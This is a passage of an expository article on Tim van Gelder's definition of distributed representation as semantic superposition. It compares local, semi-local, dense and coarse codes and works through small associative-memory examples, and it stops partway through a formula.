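# Van Gelder's definition of superposed representation, compared with local, distributed and coarse coding

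## Networks, contents and the resources that carry them

In cognitive science and the study of neural networks, a distributed representation is, roughly, one that a system spreads over many of its parts rather than keeping in one place. Around 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that this rough meaning misses what matters, and that a representation is distributed because it is superposed, meaning that the same resource encodes many contents. He was writing during a long debate about how minds represent the world, between the "classical" school, which compared thinking to the manipulation of symbols in a digital computer, and connectionists, who modelled it with networks of simple units loosely patterned on neurons. Researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks now use the word "superposition" with a related but different meaning.

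### A very small network

A connectionist network consists of units joined by connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe the standard design in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique from the classical side. Each unit sums the activity it receives along its input lines and changes its state as a function of that sum. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the activity passing along it.

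Take a network with two input units and one output unit. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the activations of the input units, that is, their values at a given moment, and $y$ for the activation of the output unit. Let the first connection have weight 2 and the second weight 1, so that

$$y = 2x_1 + x_2.$$

Most networks pass the sum through a further function, often a threshold, but this one does not. Suppose someone builds the network to give prices in a café. The input pattern $(1, 1)$ stands for coffee, $(1, -1)$ stands for tea, and the output activation is the price in coins. Coffee then costs $2 + 1 = 3$, and tea costs $2 - 1 = 1$.

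The activations change with each new drink. The weights stay the same, and Fodor and Pylyshyn describe them as the network's only form of memory. Here the designer chose both weights by hand. In most networks, a training procedure sets the weights by changing each one a little at a time in response to feedback on the network's output.

A layer is a group of units at the same stage of processing, and its activations form a list of numbers, called a vector. The café network's input layer has two units, so each of its states is a point in a plane, with coffee at $(1, 1)$ and tea at $(1, -1)$. The states of a layer with a thousand units are points in a thousand-dimensional space, and the arithmetic is the same.

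### What gives a state its content

The content of a state is what the state represents: an object, a feature, a proposition, or an association such as "coffee costs 3". In the café network, the designer stipulates the contents. Diagrams of connectionist models similarly label each unit with its content, and Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that these labels have no effect on how the machine runs. Swapping "coffee" and "tea" on the diagram would leave every activation unchanged.

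Something other than the label must therefore determine what a state represents, and philosophers disagree about what that is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, a prominent idea of the last forty years is that biological function determines it. Ruth Millikan gave this approach, called teleosemantics, its first full formulation in 1984. Van Gelder assumes that a system's states have contents, and his question about distribution is how the system lays those contents out.

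That question has no meaningful answer until one specifies which contents are at issue, which medium encodes them, and how that medium divides into parts. Changing any of these can change the answer for the same network.

Whether each content has its own unit can depend on which contents are considered. The interactive activation model of reading, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981, has one layer of units for the features of letters, one for letters and one for whole words. In the middle layer, each letter has its own unit. But that unit also helps to represent every word that contains the letter, so if the contents are words, each content uses several units and each unit serves many contents. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, used this case to argue that the many-to-many pattern cannot be what separates distributed models from local ones, since a classic local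 model has it as well.

Whether a network's representations are superposed depends on the medium considered, and a network has at least two, its activations and its weights. While the café network is working out the price of coffee, its input activations represent only coffee. Its two weights always encode both prices, and changing either weight alters both prices. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, drew the same contrast for memory. In their networks, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere", but the network can re-create them because each connection strength helps store many patterns. The answer also depends on how much of the system is taken as the medium. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed representation inside each module. Such an arrangement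 has a good deal of localization across the whole system but very little within a single module.

The division into parts is easier to overlook. It seems natural to divide the café network's input layer into its two units, and on that division both parts are active for both drinks. But one can also describe the layer by half the sum and half the difference of the activations:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

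Coffee is now $u = 1, v = 0$ and tea is $u = 0, v = 1$, so each drink has its own part. The rule for the price becomes $y = 3u + v$, which also gives each price its own weight. Only the axes have changed, and the network is the same. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by a researcher who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, sets such cases aside as a trivial kind of distribution, because a change of axes leaves the underlying geometry alone. Someone who prefers to divide the network into units can reply that the machine is built from units and connections, and that these are what damage removes. That is a reason to prefer one division over another, but anyone describing the network still has to choose a division and state it.

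The same questions arise for media that are not networks. In *Fully Distributed Representation*, Kanerva (1997) showed how to encode an ordinary computer record, which has a separate field for each item of information, as one long random string of bits with no fields. A program can still extract the items from this string. From here on, "representational resource" means the medium in which information is encoded, together with a way of dividing that medium into parts.

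### One word in four fields

By the mid-1980s "distributed representation" had become something of a slogan for connectionists, though there was less agreement on what "distributed" meant. Their best-known research programme was called parallel distributed processing (PDP). LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter that recounts van Gelder's later survey, reports that people often took distributed representations as the mark of a connectionist theory and local ones, which dedicate a representation to each item, as the mark of a classical theory.

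Hinton and colleagues' chapter defines a distributed representation as one in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many computing elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Fodor and Pylyshyn used something closer to the first of these conditions alone. They took a "distributed" network node to be one whose states correspond to activity in a group of neural units instead of a single neuron. This describes what a representation is made of but leaves open whether the same neurons also serve other representations. Distribution in this sense did not affect their own argument, because a node made of a thousand neurons can still be a semantic atom, with no meaningful parts.

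Neuroscientists used the term "distributed representation" more for functions than for items. Lancaster University's short reference entry *Distributed representation* traces this usage to connectionism and to Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski's book *The Computational Brain* (1992). In this usage, a single perceptual, cognitive or motor function may occupy physically separate regions of the nervous system, and a single region may take part in several functions. This keeps both halves of Hinton and colleagues' definition but replaces contents with functions and parts with regions.

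Psychologists of memory usually took the resource to be the weights. In a 1985 model of learning, McClelland and Rumelhart treated the memory trace of an event as a change in connection strengths, with the traces of separate events added together in the same connections. Many people had in mind a hologram, an optical recording in which each region of the plate holds information about the whole scene. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described the traditional proposals about memory as two extremes, one concept to one neuron and a "fully distributed, holographic alternative".

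These usages overlap and may share a common idea, but they do not amount to a definition. In the connectionists' own chapter, Hinton and colleagues conceded that it is hard to distinguish cleanly between distributed and local representations in a network where activation spreads. When the single unit for a concept becomes active and excites its neighbours, many units are soon active, just as they would be if the concept had been a pattern from the start. The main difference they could find was that the local network keeps one particular unit as a "handle", a convenient place to attach a name.

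If distribution is only a way of building symbols out of many small parts, a distributed network may be another machine for running the kind of symbol system classical theorists described. If distribution is a distinct kind of representation, connectionist models offer a different account of what mental representations are.

### Van Gelder's answer, 1989 to 1999

Van Gelder set out to define distribution in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, *Distributed Representation* (1989). He found it surprising that nobody had given a general and systematic account of it, when so many disputes about connectionism depended on one. He noted that researchers had reported distributed representations in many different places and described them in equally varied ways. He started from the common intuition that these cases form a natural kind, and looked for what they share. His answer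 was "semantic superposition", the representation of several contents over the same space. He defined the notion rigorously and built a mathematical framework on it, meant to cover a wide range of the standard cases and show in detail how they differ.

Van Gelder also concluded in the dissertation that distributed schemes are incompatible with both symbolic representation and representation by images, as cognitive scientists usually define them. This conclusion made his definition controversial. He thought people resisted the conclusion partly because they habitually assume that a representation must share the properties of the thing it represents. He ended with reasons to believe that minds do use distributed representation, some from neuroscience and some from rethinking the psychological demands that a mind has to meet.

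Van Gelder put the case against symbols to a wider audience in "Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic" (1990). He argued that people disagreed about whether distribution was a mere detail of implementation partly because they had not first defined it. A good definition had to be abstract enough to cover most of the standard examples and precise enough to support definite conclusions. From his own definition, he concluded that a genuinely distributed network can neither be nor implement a classical symbol system.

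That set him against connectionists as well as their critics. Hinton and colleagues had thought it more fruitful to see distributed representations as one way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks (webs of linked concepts) in parallel hardware, and wrong to treat them as an alternative to such schemes. They added that distributed representations have powerful properties that the more abstract descriptions fail to capture. Paul Smolensky had gone further in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), showing how to encode a symbolic structure, both its roles and the items that fill them, in a fully distributed way. His *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) explains that each unit computes the product of one feature of a role and one feature of its filler, and that the activity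 for all the pairs in the structure adds up over a single set of units.

Whether this is a counterexample to van Gelder's claim depends on how much "symbolic" requires. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a classical symbol for "A and B" literally contains a symbol for "A" as one of its parts. Where every unit contributes to every constituent, no separate piece of the pattern stands for "A" alone, so Smolensky's patterns are not classical symbols in this strict sense. On a weaker notion, which requires only that the network can recover "A" from the whole, superposed representations can also be symbolic.

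"What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991) is van Gelder's survey of the competing senses of "distributed". According to LibreTexts, he showed that connectionists were using the word in different ways, some of which fail to separate their representations from classical ones. One such sense is being spread over many units, since a mental image, as classical theorists conceive of it, also extends over many neurons. He again settled on superposition, which he wrote was strict enough to exclude many kinds of representation but still included "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution", whether from brain science, connectionism, psychology or optics.

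Van Gelder published a further paper, "Defining 'distributed representation'", in 1992. In his entry *Distributed vs. local representation* for *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* (Wilson and Keil, 1999), he cited that paper as an example of a general strategy of defining the various notions of distribution by the pattern of correspondence between the items a system represents and the resources that represent them. He then added that this strategy "may be misguided", because the essence of the category might turn out to be some other property, and he mentioned a suggestion by the philosopher John Haugeland as one possibility. The doubt applies to van Gelder's own definition, since superposition is itself a pattern of correspondence between contents and resources. If the strategy is wrong, his definition of 1989 to 1992 describes a real pattern, but perhaps not the one that makes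 distributed representation a distinct kind.

Nobody has settled the matter since. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, judged the two terms a poor description of how neurons encode information and called for a better taxonomy. Roy proposed a different test, by which a unit is local if one can interpret its activity without looking at other units, however many things it helps to represent. Olah, an interpretability researcher, thought that people use "distributed representation" for two different strategies, which he named composition and superposition. He said someone in neuroscience or connectionism might well have drawn the distinction already, and asked readers for references.

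## Local, distributed and coarse coding

Definitions of "distributed" are easier to compare using a few complete codes that are small enough to write out unit by unit. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised such a set in 1989, and Olah reproduces it in his note. The codes represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), which makes sixteen objects. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

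### Four codes for sixteen objects

A local code gives each content its own unit. If the contents are the sixteen objects, the code needs sixteen units, and a green square turns on only the green-square unit.

Thorpe's "semi-local" code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all. A green square turns on the green unit and the square unit. Each unit helps to represent four objects, so no unit represents only the green square. The code is still local if the contents are colours and shapes instead of objects, because each colour and each shape has its own unit.

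In the "semi-distributed" code, colour and shape still have separate groups of units, but no single colour or shape has a unit to itself. Olah gives two of the assignments, in which units A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. To illustrate the rest, B and C could stand for red, A and C for blue, and all three for yellow. D, E and F could encode the four shapes in the same way, so six units would cover all the colours and shapes.

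Thorpe's last code, which other researchers call "dense", has only four on-off units, which have $2^4 = 16$ patterns, exactly enough for the sixteen objects. Each object gets an arbitrary pattern, so no unit stands for green or for square.

The table shows a green square and a red square under each code. The dense patterns are again only examples.

| Code | Number of units | Green square | Red square | On for both |
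|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | green-square unit | red-square unit | none |
| Semi-local | 8 | green, square | red, square | square |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | A, B, D, E | B, C, D, E | B, D, E |
| Dense | 4 | 1011 | 0110 | third unit |

Each unit conveys more information in the codes with fewer units. Hinton and colleagues point out that a unit conveys one bit on average if it is on half the time, and much less if it is rarely on. If the sixteen objects are equally common, a unit in the local code is on one time in sixteen and conveys about 0.34 bits. A unit in the semi-local code is on one time in four and conveys about 0.81 bits. A unit in the dense code is on half the time and conveys one bit.

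The local code uses more units, but it can represent any set of objects at once. A red circle and a blue square turn on two units, and no other set of objects turns on the same two. In the semi-local code, that scene turns on the units for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square with a blue circle. The pattern does not specify which colour goes with which shape, which is known as the binding problem. The semi-distributed code, as filled in above, can lose even the colours. A green object and a red one together turn on A, B and C, which is the pattern for yellow.

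Later units can also read more from a local code. Suppose a unit further on takes a weighted sum of these activations and turns on if the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It should respond to green squares and red circles, but not to green circles or red squares. With the local code this is easy, since the unit only needs strong connections from the green-square and red-circle units. With the semi-local code it is impossible. Write $g$, $r$, $s$ and $c$ for the weights from the green, red, square and circle units. The unit must satisfy

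$$g + s > \theta, \quad r + c > \theta, \quad g + c \le \theta, \quad r + s \le \theta.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $g + r + s + c > 2\theta$, and adding the last two gives $g + r + s + c \le 2\theta$, so no weights satisfy all the conditions. The dense code is even more restrictive. Sixteen objects form 65,536 possible sets. A weighted sum with a threshold can pick out every set from the local code, but only 1,882 from the dense code's four on-off units. As Olah notes, a weighted sum over the dense code generally cannot even pick out most of the colours or shapes.

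Conversely, a weighted sum can detect a property that has no unit of its own in a local code. Researchers often test for a property with a "linear probe", a weighted sum of the activations that is trained to predict the property. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the four red-object units. Olah does not think this shows that the code has a feature for red.

A network can represent combinations without returning to a fully local code. Hinton and colleagues use a small language whose strings begin with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end in *g* or *f*. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. A network with units only for single letters cannot tell words from non-words, for the same reason as with the coloured shapes, but it can if it also has a unit for the pair *wi* and one for the pair *le*. Units that respond to combinations are called conjunctive.

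The same remedy helps with binding. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* takes an example from O'Reilly and Munakata (2000) in which a single conjunctive unit is added to a set of ordinary colour and shape units. If the new unit responds to several combinations, including a red triangle, but not to a red square or a blue triangle, it can distinguish a red triangle beside a blue square, which turns it on, from a red square beside a blue triangle, which does not.

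Local codes also make it harder for a network to learn new concepts, because each one needs a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. The chance that even one of them connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. In a distributed code, the network can instead create a new pattern over existing units by changing many weights slightly.

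### Coarse coding

Position, size and orientation vary continuously, so a local code must divide the range of each into small zones and assign one unit to each zone. The range of inputs that activates a unit is its receptive field. In a coarse code, these fields are large and overlap, so each input activates several units. The combination of active units gives a precise value, though no single unit does.

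Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, uses three overlapping grids of large cells to locate a point in a grid of small cells. Suppose each large cell is three small cells wide and high, and each large grid is shifted diagonally by one small cell from the one before. A dot in column 7, row 4 of the small grid turns on one large cell in each grid. The first covers columns 6 to 8 and rows 3 to 5, the second covers columns 5 to 7 and rows 2 to 4, and the third covers columns 7 to 9 and rows 4 to 6. Only column 7, row 4 lies inside all three. This code needs three units for every nine small cells, one from each grid, whereas a local code needs nine.

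Hinton and colleagues derive the general relation. They suppose that there are $n$ units, with circular fields of radius $r$ scattered at random over the space. They define accuracy, $a$, as the number of different patterns that appear as a dot moves a standard distance in a straight line. Each time the dot crosses the edge of a field, a unit switches on or off and the pattern changes. The dot passes through every field whose centre lies within $r$ of its path, and it crosses the edge of each one twice, going in and coming out. In a plane, those centres lie in a strip of fixed length and width $2r$, so their number is proportional to $n$ and to $r$. In a space of $k$ dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section has $k - 1$ dimensions, which gives

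$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}.$$

For a local code, with one small zone per unit, accuracy is proportional only to the $k$th root of $n$.

For example, suppose a large floor has 1,000 units per square metre, each with a field of radius 10 centimetres. A dot slides one metre. The strip around its path is one metre long and 20 centimetres wide, so it contains the centres of about 200 fields, and the dot crosses about 400 edges. A local code with the same number of units divides each square metre into 1,000 tiles, and the dot passes through only about 32. Matching the coarse code's 400 crossings would take 160,000 tiles per square metre. Doubling the field radius to 20 centimetres raises the coarse code's count to about 800 edges without adding units.

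The gain from broad fields depends on the dimension of the space, $k$. Specifying a short edge in three-dimensional space, with its position, orientation and end, takes six numbers, so doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by $2^5 = 32$. On a line, $k - 1$ is zero and the radius makes no difference, as Hinton also mentions. In the visual system, units that respond to complex features often have large receptive fields, which neuroscientists tend to interpret as a way to recognise something wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues suggest that the large fields may instead help to locate it accurately.

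All of this assumes that there is one dot, or that the dots are far apart. In the example with three grids, dots at column 7, row 4 and column 6, row 5 turn on five large cells between them, since both fall in the same cell of the first grid. Dots at column 6, row 4 and column 7, row 5 turn on the same five cells, so the code does not distinguish the two arrangements. Letting each unit count the dots in its field can help with a few close neighbours, but not here, because the counts are also the same. Broad fields thus improve accuracy, the precision with which the code locates one item, but reduce resolution, the ability to keep two items apart. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that the fields should be about as wide as the distance between items that are present together.

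Breadth also limits how later parts of a network can use the code. Nearby positions turn on nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effect on any later unit that adds up those units' activity. Coarse coding therefore suits tasks in which the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Most spatial tasks meet this condition at a fine enough scale.

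The idea extends to items with no natural spacing if each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units jointly pick out what their sets have in common. The semi-local code for coloured shapes works like this, since a green square is the one object that belongs both to the green things and to the squares. Hinton and colleagues apply the method to a harder case, the arbitrary link between a word's spelling and its meaning. In their model, each unit in a middle layer responds to a whole set of words, and it excites every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element of meaning turns on only if all the active middle units excite it. The elements that belong to the word always pass this test, and a wrong one passes by chance with probability

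$$f = \left[\,1 - (1 - p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}.$$

Here $u$ is the number of middle units that each word turns on, $w$ is the number of words in each unit's set, and $p$ is the proportion of words whose meaning includes the element. The term $(1-p)^{w-1}$ is the chance that none of the other words in a set has the element. If each word turns on 40 middle units and each unit responds to 160 words, there are four times as many words as middle units. In that case, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.00012 if one word in a hundred has the element, but a false alarm is almost certain if one word in ten has it. Broad sets therefore work well when each element of meaning is rare, much as broad fields work well when dots are sparse.

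*Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties* analyses memories that use a coarse code. Each symbol corresponds to a pattern of units and counts as present when all of those units are on. The main advantage is that such a memory can hold several symbols at the same time, possibly with fewer resources than a conventional scheme. But if the stored patterns together include all the units of another symbol, that symbol will count as present too.

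### Which property makes a code distributed?

Van Gelder's 1991 survey includes extendedness, the use of many units to represent one item, among the senses of "distributed". According to LibreTexts, extended codes resist damage because losing one of the units that represent a concept does not destroy the concept.

Hinton and colleagues tested this kind of resistance on a small version of their reading model. It had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle layer and 30 for elements of meaning, and it learned 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words instead of making it lose one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another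 word. Hinton and colleagues compared these errors to a form of acquired dyslexia in which a patient shown the word "peach" may say "apricot".

Extendedness explains only part of that result. It explains why no word disappeared, since each word used many middle units. It doesn't explain why the damage affected several words, which happened because each unit served many of them. A local code with a duplicate of every unit would also be extended and would survive the loss of one unit, but each of its units would serve only one content.

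A painted portrait shows the same weakness. It extends over a whole canvas, but each patch of canvas depicts one patch of the sitter, so cutting out the left ear leaves the nose untouched. Few people would call a portrait distributed in the connectionist sense. LibreTexts makes the same point with the mental images of classical theories. Extendedness is therefore too broad a criterion for distribution, even if most of the standard examples meet it.

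Counting the active units is no better a way to tell whether a code is local or distributed. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, describe a network with one unit for each letter of the alphabet. It turns on one unit when shown one letter and two units when shown two. The code would then count as local in the first case and distributed in the second, although neither the network nor its way of responding has changed. They argue that "local" and "distributed" should describe how a network represents a particular stimulus, and that the same network may represent some stimuli locally and others in a distributed way.

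Coarse coding was another candidate in van Gelder's survey. It shows how imprecise units can carry precise information, but it is one special arrangement among many. In ASCII, the standard binary code for text, "A" is 1000001 and "C" is 1000011. Spratling and Johnson treat ASCII as a standard example of a distributed code, since each bit is on for many characters. But its bits do not have broad fields centred on neighbouring values, and similar characters do not need to have similar patterns.

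LibreTexts adds that coarse coding is not unique to connectionism. Overlapping circles in a Venn diagram narrow down a location in the same way as overlapping receptive fields, and classical theories of reasoning use such diagrams. In Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, a reasoner combines sets of possible cases for each premise and looks at what remains. This is a good objection to treating coarse coding as the mark of a connectionist theory, but a weaker objection to treating it as a kind of distribution, since a classical theory might contain some distributed representations. The resemblance is also fairly abstract, because a list of possible cases need not have anything like a broadly tuned unit.

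Another possible definition is that a representation is distributed if it is made up of "microfeatures", small properties that combine to represent an item. Hinton and colleagues show how such a representation lets a network generalise from one item to similar ones. Suppose the pattern for a chimpanzee has one part shared by all apes and another specific to chimpanzees. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from all the active units, including those for apes in general. It will then also represent gorillas as liking onions, to some degree. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not, further adjustments remove the link between liking onions and the shared part, but keep the link to the part specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, with one unit per species, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections would not affect the gorilla unit, so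 the network would need an extra process to generalise.

But microfeatures do not distinguish connectionist from classical theories either. LibreTexts points out that the same feature also helps represent many concepts in classical semantic networks and in psychological theories that define concepts by lists of features. And when each microfeature has its own unit, the code is local for microfeatures, just as the semi-local code is local for colours and shapes.

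In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers gave a definition that adds a condition missing from extendedness. Like Hinton and colleagues, he requires each unit to contribute to many representations, so there is "no one unit devoted to coding a given word, object, or person". The local code with duplicate units fails this test because each unit is still devoted to one object. The semi-local code passes it for objects, since the green unit serves four of them, and so does the dense code.

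Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, later distinguished localist from distributed representations by how strongly each unit responds. A localist unit is most active for a single meaningful category, though it may respond more weakly to others. A unit for the word DOG, for example, also responds somewhat to LOG and FOG. In a distributed representation, each unit responds to several categories to the same degree, so one needs the whole pattern to know what the network has identified. This definition agrees fairly well with the 2009 one for on-off units, but the two can conflict for graded units. For example, a unit might respond at full strength to DOG and at nine-tenths of full strength to fifty other words. It is localist by the 2017 definition because it is most active for DOG. But if later layers use its activity for the other fifty words,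 it also contributes to many representations, which the 2009 definition treats as a mark of a distributed representation.

Both versions still require a theorist to specify which contents are at issue. A theorist could invent a name for whatever sets a given bit of an ASCII code and call that bit a local representation of it. Spratling and Johnson raise this difficulty for any test based on whether a unit has a clear meaning. Hinton accepts the consequence, arguing that every neuron must represent something and is in that sense a local representation. On his view, "distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between two levels, such as concepts and neurons. He compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", which also makes sense only relative to something else. Van Gelder based his criterion of superposition on one half of that relation, the use of the same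 neuron for many concepts.

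## Van Gelder's definition of superposed representation

In his 1991 survey, according to LibreTexts, van Gelder calls two contents superposed if a system uses the same resources to represent both. In a network, the shared resource can be a layer of units that holds different items as different patterns of activity, or it can be the connections, with "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder wrote that a distributed scheme generates a single point in the space of possible representations that represents many contents simultaneously.

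### The definition in symbols

The notation here is a reconstruction from the statements above, and the formal definition in van Gelder's dissertation may differ from it.

Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be two or more contents, and let $R$ be a resource together with a division into parts. For each content, collect the parts that take part in encoding it:

$$S_i = \{\,p \in R : p \text{ takes part in encoding } C_i\,\}.$$

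Call $S_i$ the support of $C_i$. In a local code, each support has one part and no two supports overlap. A representation is extended if its support has more than one part, and superposed with another if their supports overlap. These two properties are independent. Duplicating every unit in a local code makes its representations extended, but their supports still do not overlap. If a single unit represents two contents, the two representations are superposed but not extended.

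Superposition is full if every part takes part in encoding every content:

$$S_1 = S_2 = \dots = S_n = R.$$

Superposition is partial if at least one part of $R$ belongs to more than one support but some part is missing from some support. Full superposition corresponds to the strict reading of "the same resources". If two contents use exactly the same resources, their supports are equal, and if every part of $R$ is used, both supports are the whole of $R$.

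Everything now depends on the phrase "takes part in encoding", which the notation leaves undefined. A worked example shows how much it matters.

### Two associations in eight weights

An associative memory returns a stored pattern when it receives the right key. Suppose such a network has four input units and two output units, with a connection from every input to every output. Its eight weights form a table, or matrix, $W$. Each row lists the weights into one output unit, and each column lists the weights out of one input unit. As in the café network, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

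The network has to store two associations. In association A, the key $x_1$ should produce the target $t_1$, and in association B, the key $x_2$ should produce the target $t_2$, where

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1), \quad t_1 = (1, 2), \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1), \quad t_2 = (2, -1).$$

A standard storage rule takes the outer product of each target with its key and adds the two results. An outer product is a table of every entry of the target multiplied by every entry of the key. Here the rule gives

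$$W = t_1x_1^{\top} + t_2x_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 & 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying each row by $x_1$, entry by entry, and adding the products recalls association A. The top row gives $(1.5 - 0.5 + 1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 1$ and the bottom row gives $(0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2$, so the output is $(1, 2)$. With $x_2$, the top row gives $(1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 2$ and the bottom row gives $(0.5 - 1.5 + 0.5 - 1.5)/2 = -1$, so the output is $(2, -1)$. Recall is perfect because the keys are orthogonal, meaning the products of their matching entries sum to zero, so the other association adds nothing to either output.

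The top-left weight is 1.5, of which 0.5 came from association A and 1 from association B. Every other weight is also a sum of two non-zero shares. One way to define "takes part" is the storage test, by which a weight takes part in encoding an association if storing that association added something to the weight. Another is the removal test, by which a weight takes part if deleting it would change what the network recalls for that association. Deleting the top-left weight changes the output for $x_1$ from $(1, 2)$ to $(0.25, 2)$ and the output for $x_2$ from $(2, -1)$ to $(1.25, -1)$. Deleting any of the other seven weights also changes both outputs. On either test, all eight weights take part in encoding both associations, so the superposition is full. The set of weights also illustrates van Gelder's single point, since it is one point in an eight-dimensional space and represents two associations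 at once.

Keep the same keys and the same rule, but change the targets to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The weights become

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Storing association A added nothing to the bottom row, and storing association B added nothing to the top row, so by the storage test each association has its own row. Each association extends over four weights but shares none of them, so the matrix is extended but not superposed.

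The removal test gives a different result. Deleting the top-left weight weakens association A, whose output falls from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.75, 0)$, but it also changes the output for $x_2$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.25, 1)$. The top row gives zero for $x_2$ only because the contributions of its four weights cancel. If association B includes the requirement that the first output stay at zero, the top row helps to meet it. On that view the matrix is fully superposed, and so is almost any network whose keys use the same input units, whatever its targets. One could object that this is too generous, because the top row merely avoids interfering with association B and doesn't encode it.

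Now change the targets to $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The rule gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Recall is still perfect, but half the weights are zero. Each zero is the sum of 0.5 from one association and −0.5 from the other. These weights encode both associations by the storage test, since both contributed to them, but neither by the removal test, since deleting a zero-weight connection changes nothing. The removal test is therefore the stricter one here, though it was the more lenient one for the previous matrix.

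Each test has a drawback. An engineer could write the same eight numbers into a network by hand, or leave out the four idle connections, and the network would behave identically. Under the storage test, one network would count as fully superposed and a perfect copy would not, because the two networks got their weights in different ways. The removal test avoids this problem, but it makes the degree of superposition depend on whether one counts connections that do nothing. The superposition is partial over all eight connections but full over the four with non-zero weights, because deleting any of those four disturbs both associations.

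A third option is to test whether changing a weight, instead of deleting it, would alter what the network recalls. Raising one of the zero weights to 0.5 would disturb both associations. But changing any weight on a connection from an input unit that both keys use would also disturb both, so this test reveals almost nothing about what the network has stored.

Asking what a change would do works better for activations, where the same difficulty arises for units that are off. In the dense code for coloured shapes, a green square is the pattern 1011. The zero matters as much as the ones, because turning that unit on would give the pattern for a different object. In the local code, fifteen units are off for a green square. If all of them take part in encoding it, even a local code is fully superposed, and the definition excludes nothing. But turning on a second unit in the local code adds another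 object and leaves the green square in place, so the units that are off play no part in representing it.

The statements that LibreTexts reports from van Gelder's survey fit any of these tests. The removal test seems better for determining what a network's weights represent now, because everything the network does next depends on its present weights and not on how it acquired them. The storage test suits the question of how a memory laid down its traces.

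### Three ways it comes in degrees

Van Gelder recognised that superposition has degrees, and LibreTexts lists three ways in which it can vary. One is the share of the resource that the contents have in common, since a system may not use all of its resources for all of its contents. Suppose the memory stores the targets $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the same keys as before. By the storage test, association A uses all eight weights and association B uses only the bottom row, so they share half the matrix. For two contents, a natural measure is the number of shared parts divided by the number that either content uses:

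$$\frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}.$$

This value is 1 for full superposition and 0 for none. In the codes for coloured shapes, a green square and a red square share one unit of three in the semi-local code and three of five in the semi-distributed code, counting only the units that are on.

The degree of superposition also depends on how one defines and measures the resource. If each weight counts as a part, the matrix with a row for each association has no superposition, because no weight holds a share of both associations. If each part is instead a column, made up of all the connections leaving one input unit, the same matrix is fully superposed, because every column has one weight from association A and one from association B. Merging parts can create superposition where there was none, but it can never undo full superposition, because a merged part helps represent everything its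 members did. If the whole resource counts as one part, any two contents it holds are fully superposed. A claim of superposition therefore means more when it holds for a fine division of the resource.

Finally, superposition can vary with the number of contents that a resource represents. Eight weights that store four associations are shared more than eight weights that store two. How many contents a resource can hold depends on how much they interfere. Four input units allow only four mutually orthogonal keys, so the storage rule above can hold at most four associations without error. The two remaining keys would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, -1, 1)$.

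If a new key overlaps with the old ones, errors appear at once. Return to the original targets, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$, and add a third association, from the key $x_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, -1)$ to the target $t_3 = (2, 2)$. Multiplying the matching entries of $x_3$ and $x_1$ and adding gives 0.5, and so does the same calculation with $x_2$. The general formula for recall is

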